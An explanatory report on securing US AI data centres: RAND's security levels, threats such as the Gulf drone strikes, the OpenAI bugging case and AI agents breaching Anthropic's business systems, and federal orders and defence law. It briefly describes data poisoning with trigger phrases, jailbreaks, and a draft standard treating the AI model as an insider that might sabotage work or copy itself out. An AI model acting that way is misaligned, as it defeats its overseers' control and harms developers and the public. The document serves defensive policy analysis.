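# Federal Security Guidelines for AI Data Centres and the Role of Military and Intelligence Agencies

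## What is in an AI data centre, and what would security guidelines protect?

Federal security guidelines for AI data centres are measures that the United States government recommends, or could require, to prevent theft, sabotage and physical attack at the sites where companies train and run large artificial intelligence models. Private companies build and run most of these sites, but the most capable attackers work for foreign states. This raises the question of what part, if any, the armed forces and intelligence agencies should play in defending the sites.

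### The site

An AI data centre is a building or campus that houses specialised chips and the power, cooling and networks they need. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of such sites from satellite images and permits, treats several buildings as one data centre if they are near each other (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart) and share a hardware owner or an operator. Most of the chips are Nvidia graphics processors or custom designs such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. During training, many thousands of chips work together to adjust the numbers inside a model, called weights. After training, chips hold the weights in memory and use them to answer requests.

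The chips sit in servers, which are mounted in racks. A very fast internal network connects the chips so they can work together on one computation, and separate links let administrators manage the machines. External connections bring in data, code and users' requests, and send out the answers. Almost all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, so chillers and fans have to run whenever the chips do. Computers control much of this cooling equipment, and an intruder who took over the building controls could shut down the site without accessing a server. The data centre's workers include guards, electricians, technicians who replace failed parts, contractors working on the next hall, and engineers who log in from offices in other cities.

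The largest known example in late 2026 is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI estimates that its computing hardware can draw 1,246 megawatts of electricity and has the computing capacity of 1.475 million Nvidia H100 chips. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch's power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about four times in five, which gives a range of roughly 890 to 1,740 megawatts for Colossus 2. At a typical site, cooling and other overheads add another 20 to 50 per cent to the power that the computing hardware draws.

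A site of this size cannot be hidden from satellites. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) follows the construction almost month by month: 121 chillers and a battery facility by September 2025, gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, then long arrays of outdoor fans. Epoch infers the computing capacity partly from that cooling equipment. Anyone else who buys satellite images can do the same, and can see which outdoor equipment the chips depend on. In August 2026, when the site stood at 946 megawatts, Epoch put its capital cost at $35.8 billion. Epoch's wider survey covers 99 AI data centres, most of them in the United States, so a federal policy would have to cover dozens of sites.

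### Who owns what

Several companies often run a single AI data centre. At Colossus 2, SpaceXAI owns the chips, but Anthropic and the coding-tool maker Cursor use them too. The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, where the model developer OpenAI is the main user, splits the roles further. Lancium owns the land and the electrical infrastructure, according to the online directory Datacenter Observer. Crusoe builds and operates the halls, and Oracle, the cloud tenant, fills them with its own chips and sells the computing to OpenAI. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* put Oracle's part at 302,400 Nvidia B300 chips, 824 megawatts and $31.2 billion by November 2026.

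The campus has a second tenant, Microsoft. According to the public list *AI datacenters*, OpenAI and Oracle gave up six buildings planned for the site, and Microsoft then arranged with Crusoe to lease them, along with 700 megawatts of capacity. Competing firms may therefore share the same fenced site.

Each party controls something different, which matters for any guideline. A rule about perimeter fences might fall on the landowner, and one about guards on the operator. The cloud tenant buys and maintains the servers. The developer decides who may access the weights and usually writes the software that handles them. If a rule names only the developer, the developer must pass part of it on to the other firms through its leases and cloud contracts, and those firms may have other customers who want different things.

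### What there is to protect

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which gave the field most of its vocabulary, treats a model's weights as the first thing to protect. The weights are a set of files produced by very expensive training. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief who copies the files avoids that expense and needs only the model's basic design and enough chips to run it. RAND then put the cost of running it at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the non-profit Security Level 5 Task Force, pointed out in a talk, *Security* (2025), that the thief can also remove the safety training that the developer added before release.

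Weights take up terabytes, and few people need to read the whole file, so a site can help protect them by restricting copying and watching for large transfers.

Research methods lack that property. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to the 2024 report, cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Such a method may fit into a few lines of code or a conversation at a party. It also stays useful for longer than a stolen model, because a thief with the necessary chips, data and engineers can apply it to each new generation of models. Methods exist on laptops, in chat messages and in researchers' heads as well as on servers. Even a perfectly secure data centre would therefore protect them only in part, and guidelines that cover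 only the data centre would mainly protect model weights.

Another asset is customers' data, meaning the documents and questions that people and firms send to a model and the answers they receive. The chips are valuable in themselves, and an attacker may want to steal or tamper with them. The last asset is continuity of service, because customers and the developer's own research depend on it.

Security engineers classify harm to such assets by which of three properties is lost: confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read something, and it is lost when an employee copies the weights onto a drive and sells them. Integrity means that nobody has altered the asset without permission. It is lost when an attacker slips doctored text into the training data, so that the finished model misbehaves whenever it meets a certain phrase. Availability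 means that the system works when its owner needs it. It is lost when someone wrecks the electrical transformers and the chips have no power, even though the weights are still secret and unaltered.

The three can conflict. Under RAND's strictest level, staff may not plug an outside device into the isolated network even to fix a critical fault, which protects secrecy but prolongs the outage.

RAND's 2024 report deals only with the theft of weights, and leaves integrity and availability aside. Thiergart argued in the same talk that sabotage could come to matter more than theft. Suppose a rival state has models as good as the American ones. It gains little by stealing, but if AI systems are by then doing much of the research themselves, a setback of weeks or even days might decide who leads. That is a conjecture about how fast such research would go, and Thiergart conceded that nobody knows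 how long a setback would have to last. It does explain why the first attempt at a full standard has a wider scope. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the Task Force's preliminary draft, make confidentiality, integrity and availability all objectives, and extend them to research software and to the models' inputs and outputs. (An attacker can poison inputs, and can use outputs to train an imitation.)

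### Five levels of attacker

How much protection is enough depends on who is coming. RAND sorted attacks into five classes by the people, time and money behind them, and then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the class with the same number. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions, which come down to this:

| Level | Attack it is meant to stop | People and time | Budget for the operation |
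|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professional attacks | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an employee with access | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 people from several trades, a year | Up to $10 million |
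| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years | Up to $1 billion |

The scale grades operations rather than countries. RAND estimated that each of the top cyber powers can mount an SL4-class operation more than a hundred times a year, but an SL5-class operation only against a handful of targets. A site that withstands a state's routine spying might still fall to the same state if its leaders make stealing that site's model one of their highest priorities.

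Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft to defend against the top class of attacker, which has the equivalent of 1,000 experts with skills years ahead of anything public, working for years with up to $1 billion. The attacker can also use a state's infrastructure and the access that state has built up over decades, and can combine hacking with bribed employees, doctored equipment and physical entry. The draft is mainly meant for a developer close to fully automating AI research. It also treats the AI model itself as a possible insider threat, since the model might try to sabotage work or copy itself to outside systems, but this first version has no measures specific to this threat.

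No level guarantees security. RAND wrote that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attacks in question, but that one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of them. RAND listed 38 distinct ways to get at weights, and strength against one does not make up for weakness against another. For example, even the best encryption on one copy of the weights does not protect a forgotten second copy. The benchmarks are based on interviews with about thirty experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about each higher level. A few thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an SL5-class operation. Given this disagreement, the upper levels are best read as informed judgements about what should help. Nobody has publicly tested them against the attackers they name.

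In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach and expected that achieving it would require help from the national security agencies. Thiergart guessed in May 2025, well over a year ago, that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. The Task Force wants SL5 to be an option by 2028 or 2029. Developers may choose different levels for different assets, such as SL4 for weights and SL2 for research methods, so saying that a company "is at SL3" means little unless the assets are specified.

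### From advice to law

A voluntary guideline is advice, though the word "guideline" can sound more binding. For example, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is accepting public comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about how to measure what AI adds to a person's abilities. A company that ignores the final text will not break any law.

A technical standard sets out more detailed requirements, so that an assessor can check a site against them. NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, serves this purpose across the federal government. The SL5 draft is an overlay on that catalogue, so it lists only what a site must add or change. A standard is not binding until a contract or a law refers to it.

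A contract condition binds only firms that want the sale. The Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for its suppliers, which RAND includes in SL3, works this way, so a developer with no defence business can ignore it. Binding regulation applies whether or not a firm sells to the government. It needs statutory authority and normally comes with inspectors and penalties.

The same requirement, such as two guards at every entrance, could appear in any of these forms, and much of the argument over federal guidelines is about the form more than the requirement itself. RAND called its levels "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", so if a law simply ordered companies to "meet SL4", someone would still have to write the compliance test and assess companies against it.

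### The agencies

Several federal bodies could do that writing and marking, or help with the defence itself.

- The Pentagon is the Department of Defense, which runs the armed forces. Recent executive documents call it the Department of War, though NIST's website still uses the older name.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign signals intelligence, and protects the government's most sensitive military and intelligence systems.
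- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, advises civilian agencies and the private owners of critical infrastructure.
- The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates espionage, sabotage and computer crime inside the country.
- The Director of National Intelligence oversees the intelligence agencies as a group. The director's office publishes the construction rules for rooms that hold the most sensitive secrets, and the SL5 draft borrows from them.
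- The Energy Department runs the national laboratories and the nuclear weapons complex, and so has long experience of guarding sites that foreign states would like to enter.
- NIST, part of the Commerce Department, writes standards and has no police powers. It houses the government's AI testing centre, CAISI.

The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. On its page, NIST now calls it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The new name was in use by 12 October 2026, when it appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Federal documents from before the latest change use "CAISI".

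According to NIST, the centre develops guidelines, makes voluntary agreements with developers, runs unclassified tests of models and coordinates with the defence and intelligence agencies. NIST lists no power to inspect data centres or fine their owners. The centre is also small. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, it receives $10 million a year, had no permanent director in November 2026, and had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

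## Who threatens these sites, and what has happened so far?

An attacker may want to shut an AI data centre down, steal model weights, corrupt a model, obtain the chips, or gain access for later use. There is more evidence for some of these aims than for others. Iran has knocked commercial cloud data centres out of service with drones. No foreign state is publicly confirmed to have stolen a frontier model's weights, although much of the policy debate is about such theft.

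| Aim | Main routes | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Shut the site down | Drone or missile, hacked cooling or power controls, arson | Documented at cloud data centres in the Gulf; hacked cooling documented elsewhere |
| Steal weights | Remote intrusion, insider, supplier's software | No confirmed case; comparable thefts documented elsewhere |
| Corrupt a model or its data | Tampered equipment, insider, remote intrusion | Argued to be possible |
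| Obtain chips | Illegal export, theft from the site | Criminal charges over illegal export; theft from a site only argued to be possible |
| Gain a foothold | Remote intrusion, tampered equipment | US warnings about infrastructure networks; no public case at an AI data centre |

### Shutting a site down

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. The next day, customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, began reporting outages in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Amazon at first said only that "objects" had hit data centres in the Emirates and caused "sparks and fire". 404 Media reported in *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* that about 60 services went down. On 2 March, Amazon gave more detail in a notice that w.media printed in *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. It said drones had directly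 struck two facilities in the Emirates, and a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain.

Chan (2026) reported in *Iran's revenge* that the strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and that water from the firefighting caused further damage. Banking, payments, delivery apps and business software had outages across the region, according to Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026).

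AWS blamed drones and "the ongoing conflict" without naming an attacker. Iran's Fars News Agency wrote on Telegram that the Bahrain site was deliberately targeted to find out how such centres support the enemy's military. Fortune noted that the American armed forces use AWS and run Anthropic's model Claude on it for some intelligence work. That does not mean the work ran in the Gulf.

Drone activity disrupted AWS's Bahrain region again in late March, although AWS did not confirm direct damage, according to Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026). On 1 April Iran struck an Amazon facility there, and Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire, according to News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed the site and claimed a strike on an Oracle data centre in Dubai, according to bne IntelliNews's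 *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026). In July they again claimed to have destroyed Amazon's Bahrain site. AWS's status page did not confirm this, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain*, and Bahrain said it had intercepted that day's attacks, according to The Jerusalem Post. The Guards' claims are therefore good evidence that they intend to attack these sites, but weak evidence of how much damage they have done.

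On 15 September AWS said it could not restart its damaged Bahrain sites or one of those in the Emirates, and that it had "exhausted every option" for recovering data that customers had kept only in Bahrain, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). Most customers in the Emirates had resumed operations elsewhere from backups or copies. AWS divides each region into at least three separate zones within 100 km of one another, so that the others can take over if one fails. In Bahrain the damage reached several zones at once and exceeded what AWS had designed for, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). OpenAI had still not signed a lease at the vast complex planned for Abu Dhabi, according to the Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026).

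American sites lie far beyond the range of the drones Iran used, so the strikes mostly show what a state will target once a war has begun. The Amazon sites were general-purpose cloud facilities, and a large training campus would be harder to replace. A bank can move its website to spare servers in another country, and a developer can keep a copy of its weights elsewhere, but nobody has a spare campus on the scale of Colossus 2. Chan pointed out that the guards, fences, cameras and alarms at AWS sites are there to keep out intruders and do nothing against missiles.

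Hackers can also disable a site's cooling. In October 2026 attackers took over refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets and raised the temperature, forcing the affected stores to throw away stock. WilmerHale, a law firm that advises data centre developers, cites the case as a warning in *Data Center Security* (2026). Supermarket fridges are presumably easier to hack than the chillers at a billion-dollar data centre campus, but both depend on networked controllers.

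Some attackers are individuals rather than states. In April 2026 San Francisco police arrested a 20-year-old man on suspicion of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and making threats outside the company's headquarters, according to Dawn's *Suspect arrested after Molotov cocktail attack at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* (2026). Prosecutors charged him with attempting to kill Altman and a security guard. According to court documents cited in 2 News' *OpenAI Fire Arrest* (2026), he opposed AI and had a list of other executives. RAND's scale ranks attackers by their ability to steal model weights, so a lone arsonist would be at the very bottom, but arson takes far less skill than stealing weights.

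### Stealing weights

To steal model weights, a thief has to get into the network or recruit an insider, reach a machine that can read the files, and move terabytes of data out without being stopped. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes three routes out: the site's main network, the administrators' separate network, and a covert channel unknown to the defenders.

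The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. Two incidents at leading developers in October 2026 provide useful evidence about how people gain access, though in both cases the company said its weights were untouched.

On 30 September, OpenAI staff found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference room television. The room had no camera, but footage from elsewhere in the office showed an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, near it about half a dozen times that month, although he had no authority to enter, according to the criminal complaint. OpenAI then installed a camera, which the FBI says recorded him going in and checking behind the television. Agents arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him. The company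 said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026).

Whether a foreign state was involved is disputed. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan was in contact with the Saudi royal family and preparing to leave the country, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). They also say a Saudi military official booked the flight on which his wife and baby son left. His lawyer says the official is the wife's brother-in-law and that she left because of a visa problem. Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November to one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report based on one in the Wall Street Journal.

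On 24 November a judge allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding "no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume the investigation was complete, according to CNBC's account in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

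Even if every allegation is true, this was an attempt to overhear executives in an office, probably to learn about plans and research methods. Guidelines for data centres would not have prevented it.

The second incident involved Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former members of the now-defunct Department of Government Efficiency. Its AI agents got into Anthropic's internal systems in less than twelve hours through flaws in administrative and sales software made by other companies. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, the workplace chat service. Anthropic confirmed the access but said it covered a limited set of information from its IT, sales and human resources systems, and that source code, model weights and users' conversations with Claude were safe. It also said that its monitoring had detected part of the activity before Cathedral reported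 it, and that it cut off access the same day. Crónica Viva's *Agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026) relays these details from the Washington Post.

The two companies disagree about what the intrusion means. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security and of breaking the rules of Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which lets outsiders look for flaws. Cathedral said it had followed the standards of security research (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). A start-up's agents needed less than a day, which suggests that a state service could get at least as far. But a developer probably guards its salary records less closely than its weights, so the intrusion is weak evidence of how hard the weights would have been to reach. It does show that a leading developer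 can be breached through a supplier.

In 2024 the Justice Department announced an indictment that accused a Google engineer of copying AI trade secrets to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese companies. There is also a precedent for a state recruiting inside an American technology firm. In *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, the department accused two Twitter employees of passing information about users, including dissidents, to Saudi officials.

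The theft of plans for the F-35 fighter may be the closest parallel to an attack on a data centre with several owners. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish said that Chinese attackers broke into some of the less secure contractors and used that access to reach others. Ladish runs the non-profit Palisade Research and used to work on security at Anthropic. The Abilene campus is also split among several firms, so an attacker could choose which one to break into first.

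### Corrupted models, smuggled chips and footholds

Corrupting a model is the least documented of the five aims. Specialists worry most about supply-chain tampering, in which someone alters a chip, a cable or a part of the power or cooling system before it arrives, giving the attacker a hidden way in. IAPS considers components made in China especially risky, though products from elsewhere may also be open to tampering. An insider or a remote intruder could instead alter the training data or the model's files directly. The concern rests on reasoning about what a capable state could do. Of all the attacks, this one's absence from the record is the easiest to explain, because a subtly altered model keeps working and the victim may blame any odd behaviour on ordinary training errors.

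The documented crime involving AI chips is smuggling. In November 2025, federal prosecutors charged two Americans and two Chinese nationals with conspiring to export Nvidia processors to China illegally, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). None of them is accused of stealing servers from a data centre. As long as a front company can buy the hardware, burglary looks like the harder way to get it, and fences and guards at AI data centres do little to prevent smuggling. A buyer can also rent computing time, which is why WilmerHale tells operators to check who their tenants and cloud customers are.

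The last aim is to gain access to a network now in order to cause disruption in a future crisis or war. US agencies warn that state-sponsored hackers are doing this, which they call "pre-positioning", on the networks of critical infrastructure. Chinese state-sponsored groups have stayed undetected inside important American networks for months or even years, according to IAPS. These warnings concern infrastructure in general, and there is no publicly known case of such an intruder inside an AI data centre. But an intruder with access to a utility's controls could cut the power to a data centre that relies on the local grid, without entering the data centre's own network. It is also hard to tell an intruder's intentions from access alone, because the same access can be used for sabotage or spying.

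### How well would today's sites hold?

The fullest public study of the sites themselves is IAPS's, by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich, who drew on interviews with and input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. They conclude that AI data centres "are not on track to be secure against advanced nation-state threats". They looked for weaknesses that are peculiar to AI hardware, that only a state could exploit, or that fall between several vendors so that none of them feels responsible. Three kinds of attack stand out as neglected:

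- In a side-channel attack, the attacker measures a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions and works out secrets from them, such as the key that decrypts the weights. AI chips are probably poorly defended against this. Their designs are secret, so outside researchers struggle to check.
- In a hardware supply-chain attack, the tampering happens before installation.
- In weight exfiltration, an attacker who already has access moves the files out. Here the authors are more hopeful, because the size of the files makes them easier to defend than ideas.

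The underlying problem is one of incentives. If a rival state steals a model, the developer loses money, but competitors and the country's security suffer too, and the developer does not pay for that part of the damage. It will therefore tend to spend too little on protection. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich add that delay is expensive, since it is cheaper to build protection in than to retrofit it, and companies are building at a record rate. They make four recommendations to governments:

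1. Develop a security standard for AI data centres, starting with current best practice and working up to defences against states. In the United States, NIST would write it with help from CAISI, the Pentagon, the NSA and others.
2. Pay for research on the neglected defences, for instance through DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for long-shot technology.
3. Have AI companies and governments exchange information about incidents and near misses.
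4. Find out which components come from China and move those supply chains to more trusted places.

No standard specific to AI data centres existed when the recommendations were written. The Security Level 5 Task Force has since published its preliminary draft, so the first recommendation is partly under way, though without government backing.

Public evidence about the security levels AI developers have reached consists mostly of informed guesses. In February 2024 Jeffrey Ladish put most laboratories between SL2 and SL3, and Thiergart's guess in May 2025 was similar. Ladish thought commercial incentives might get a company to SL3 or perhaps SL4, but not to SL5. Both estimates are old by the standards of this industry, and neither came from an audit.

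Twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. These documents describe how the companies plan to manage risks as their models improve. Most such measures remain voluntary, and an outsider cannot tell from a framework whether a particular data centre would withstand a particular attack.

Later publications agree with the pessimists. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry and government and concluded that states pose threats no single company can handle. But these sources are not independent of one another. Brass Gershovich co-wrote this paper, the IAPS study and RAND's work on research methods, and Ladish acknowledged that conversations with RAND's authors had shaped his views. Gekker and two of the co-authors work for Irregular, a company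 that sells security testing to AI laboratories, and the paper discloses that Irregular could profit if its recommendations were adopted. These ties don't make the judgement wrong, but they make the agreement weaker evidence than the number of publications suggests.

### Is the danger inflated?

No state has been publicly confirmed to have stolen a frontier model, even though these models have been obvious targets for years. A sceptic can cite this as a reason to doubt the threat. The usual reply is that a competent state would steal in secret. That reply alone doesn't show that any thefts have happened, because it is consistent with many thefts or none.

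The disagreement is really about how often such a theft would become public. Suppose someone starts out thinking it as likely as not that a state has already stolen a frontier model. If nine in ten such thefts would come to light, the silence so far should bring that estimate down to about 9 per cent. If only two in ten would, it should fall only to about 44 per cent. (The starting point is arbitrary, and only the size of the drop matters.)

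Some evidence favours the lower rate of discovery. Jeffrey Ladish argued that most state intrusions are never detected, since most of the targets named in leaked NSA records never appeared in public disclosures. He gave no figures, and those targets were not AI companies watching for such intrusions. Detected breaches are not always made public either. According to IAPS, OpenAI chose not to notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone. Anthropic said its monitoring caught only part of what Cathedral's agents did.

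However, defenders can watch for the large transfers that stealing weights requires. Clumsy insiders also end up in court, and the OpenAI case was public within two weeks of the device being discovered. So the silence is fairly good evidence that crude thefts by employees are rare, but weak evidence about whether a leading intelligence service has carried out a patient remote operation.

Sceptics are therefore right that state theft of weights is not an established fact, and that a lack of public reports is not evidence of it. The case for stronger protection against theft has to rest on states' motives, what they have stolen elsewhere, and the weakness of present defences. For sabotage, the Gulf strikes provide direct public evidence of the threat. Requiring developers to report every serious breach to the government, along the lines of IAPS's third recommendation, would help settle the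 argument about theft, because officials would at least know about the thefts that developers had noticed.

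## What do federal policy and law already require?

No federal law requires a company to meet a set security standard simply because it runs a large AI data centre. Presidents and Congress have produced a series of measures on the subject since January 2025. Almost all of them instruct federal agencies, and the few that apply to companies do so through a lease, a contract or an invitation.

Most of the federal measures are executive orders or presidential memoranda, in which a president tells agencies how to use powers they already have. A president can tell the Pentagon to put a security clause in its leases, but an agency needs a statute to impose the same duty on a company that wants nothing from the government. Orders are also easy to undo, and the first lasted about six months.

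### Leases on federal land, January to July 2025

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (White House, 2025), on 14 January 2025, six days before leaving office. It directed the Pentagon and the Energy Department each to find at least three suitable sites on federal land, if possible, and lease them to companies that would build "frontier AI data centers" there. The order defined these as data centres that can train a model that roughly matches or surpasses the best of its time. It aimed to have them fully operating by the end of 2027.

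An applicant had to submit a plan of proposed security measures, including rules on which people and materials could enter the site. The two departments had to consider those measures, and the applicant's ability to carry them out, when they chose the winners. The lease had to require the company to follow technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, which covered model weights as well as buildings and equipment. NIST and the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) were to pick the standards after consulting the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence. The company also had to report who was investing in the site and exclude any investor or participant whom either department rejected on national security grounds.

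The strictest term required the Pentagon to issue regulations within a year setting "heightened safeguards" for the computing equipment at sites on its land. The regulations had to carry penalties and include the high-impact standards of FedRAMP, the government's approval scheme for cloud services. The Energy Department had to impose much the same rules on its own land, as far as the law allowed.

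This would have been the closest thing yet to a binding federal standard for privately owned frontier data centres, but it would have applied only to companies leasing federal land.

President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, nearly six months before the hardware regulations were due, in one sentence of Executive Order 14318. That order, the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), speeds up permits and directs the Commerce Department to launch financial support, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives. A project can qualify by committing at least $500 million or by adding more than 100 megawatts of electrical load, about a twelfth of Epoch AI's estimate for the computing hardware at Colossus 2.

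The new order does not require companies to meet a security standard in return for that help. It requires only that agencies identify existing support "consistent with the protection of national security", and that leases of military land be subject to "security and force protection considerations". The government could have asked for better protection in exchange, since it was offering things that developers badly want. The order's stated aim was to ease regulatory burdens, and its supporters could reply that falling behind in construction is also a security risk. But a site built without such conditions will cost more to secure afterwards, as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warned.

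### The AI Action Plan

On the day of the revocation, the administration published its AI Action Plan, a long list of policy recommendations. One is that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST, including CAISI, work with industry to create technical standards for high-security AI data centres. The National Security Council is the president's forum for coordinating foreign and defence policy.

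This recommendation appears under a heading about data centres for military and intelligence use. According to the plan, agencies will probably use AI on some of the government's most sensitive data, so the sites that run it must withstand attacks by the most capable states. The recommendation does not cover private sites that serve the public, though they hold similar chips and may hold the same models.

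The plan sets no deadline for the standards and binds no company. Federal agencies do not appear to have published a standard in response. The Security Level 5 Task Force's draft addresses similar topics, but a non-profit wrote it and no agency has adopted it. If agencies finish a standard for their own sites, extending it to commercial ones would take a separate decision. It would probably also take a different text, because commercial sites earn their money by answering requests from outside and so cannot disconnect from the internet as classified ones can.

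### The defence act for 2026

Congress's annual defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. Three of its sections relate most directly to the security of AI systems.

Section 1512 concerns the Pentagon's own use of AI and places no duties on private data centres. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) summarises it as requiring a cybersecurity and governance policy for every AI system used within the department. The policy must build on the department's existing cybersecurity rules and deal with counterfeit parts, poisoned training data, unauthorised access and "jailbreaks", which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training.

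U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) is the more important provision here because it can apply to private companies. It requires the Pentagon to develop a framework of physical and cyber security practices, then amend its purchasing rules, or do something similar, so that its AI contractors have to follow them.

Congress requires the framework to cover insider threats, staff training, supply chains, tampering, theft, monitoring and incident reporting. The framework must draw on NIST's catalogue of controls where feasible and extend the existing certification scheme for defence suppliers. Protection must be proportionate to the harm that theft or tampering would do. For the most capable AI systems, including commercial ones, the strictest tier must give protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems", the government's category for its most sensitive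 military and intelligence networks.

Other parts of the section support a milder rule. The requirements must be "narrowly tailored" as far as practicable, and the Pentagon must weigh the benefit of reducing risk against the drawback of slowing AI development. The statute therefore lets the officials who write the rule make it demanding or mild.

The rule's reach would depend on two definitions. The covered technology is any AI system that the Pentagon acquires, plus everything that went into making it: the code, weights, training data and details of the methods. A "covered entity" is any organisation that develops, deploys, stores or hosts this technology under a contract or other agreement with the Pentagon. That could include a cloud company as well as a developer. It would not directly include a landlord or builder without such an agreement, so at a campus with several owners, like Abilene,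 a contractor might have to pass the duties on through its leases.

Congress set no date for the framework or for the change in purchasing rules. The only deadline is for a progress update to the congressional defence committees, due within 180 days (by 16 June 2026). The update need not be public, and no finished framework appears to have been published. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to act but imposes no new duty on contractors until the purchasing rules change.

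A third provision, section 6601, requires the director of the NSA to develop guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states. According to the Congressional Research Service, the guidance must identify weak points in cybersecurity and in the AI supply chain. This section comes closer than the other two to addressing the threat to private sites, but the guidance is only advisory.

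### The June 2026 order on frontier models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order is mostly about the threat AI models pose to other people's computers. Advanced models had become good at finding flaws in software, and the administration wanted agencies and critical industries to fix those flaws before attackers could use them.

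Parts of the order require agencies to act within 30 days. CISA, for example, had to issue directives to strengthen the defences of civilian federal systems. The Treasury, working with the NSA and CISA, had to set up a clearinghouse that finds software flaws, checks them and coordinates the patches. AI companies and infrastructure operators can choose whether to take part. The clearinghouse could help an AI data centre indirectly. For example, an early patch might have closed the route that Cathedral's agents took into Anthropic's systems.

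The order also creates a voluntary scheme for examining new models. The director of the NSA uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The deadline for this scheme is 1 August 2026, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026).

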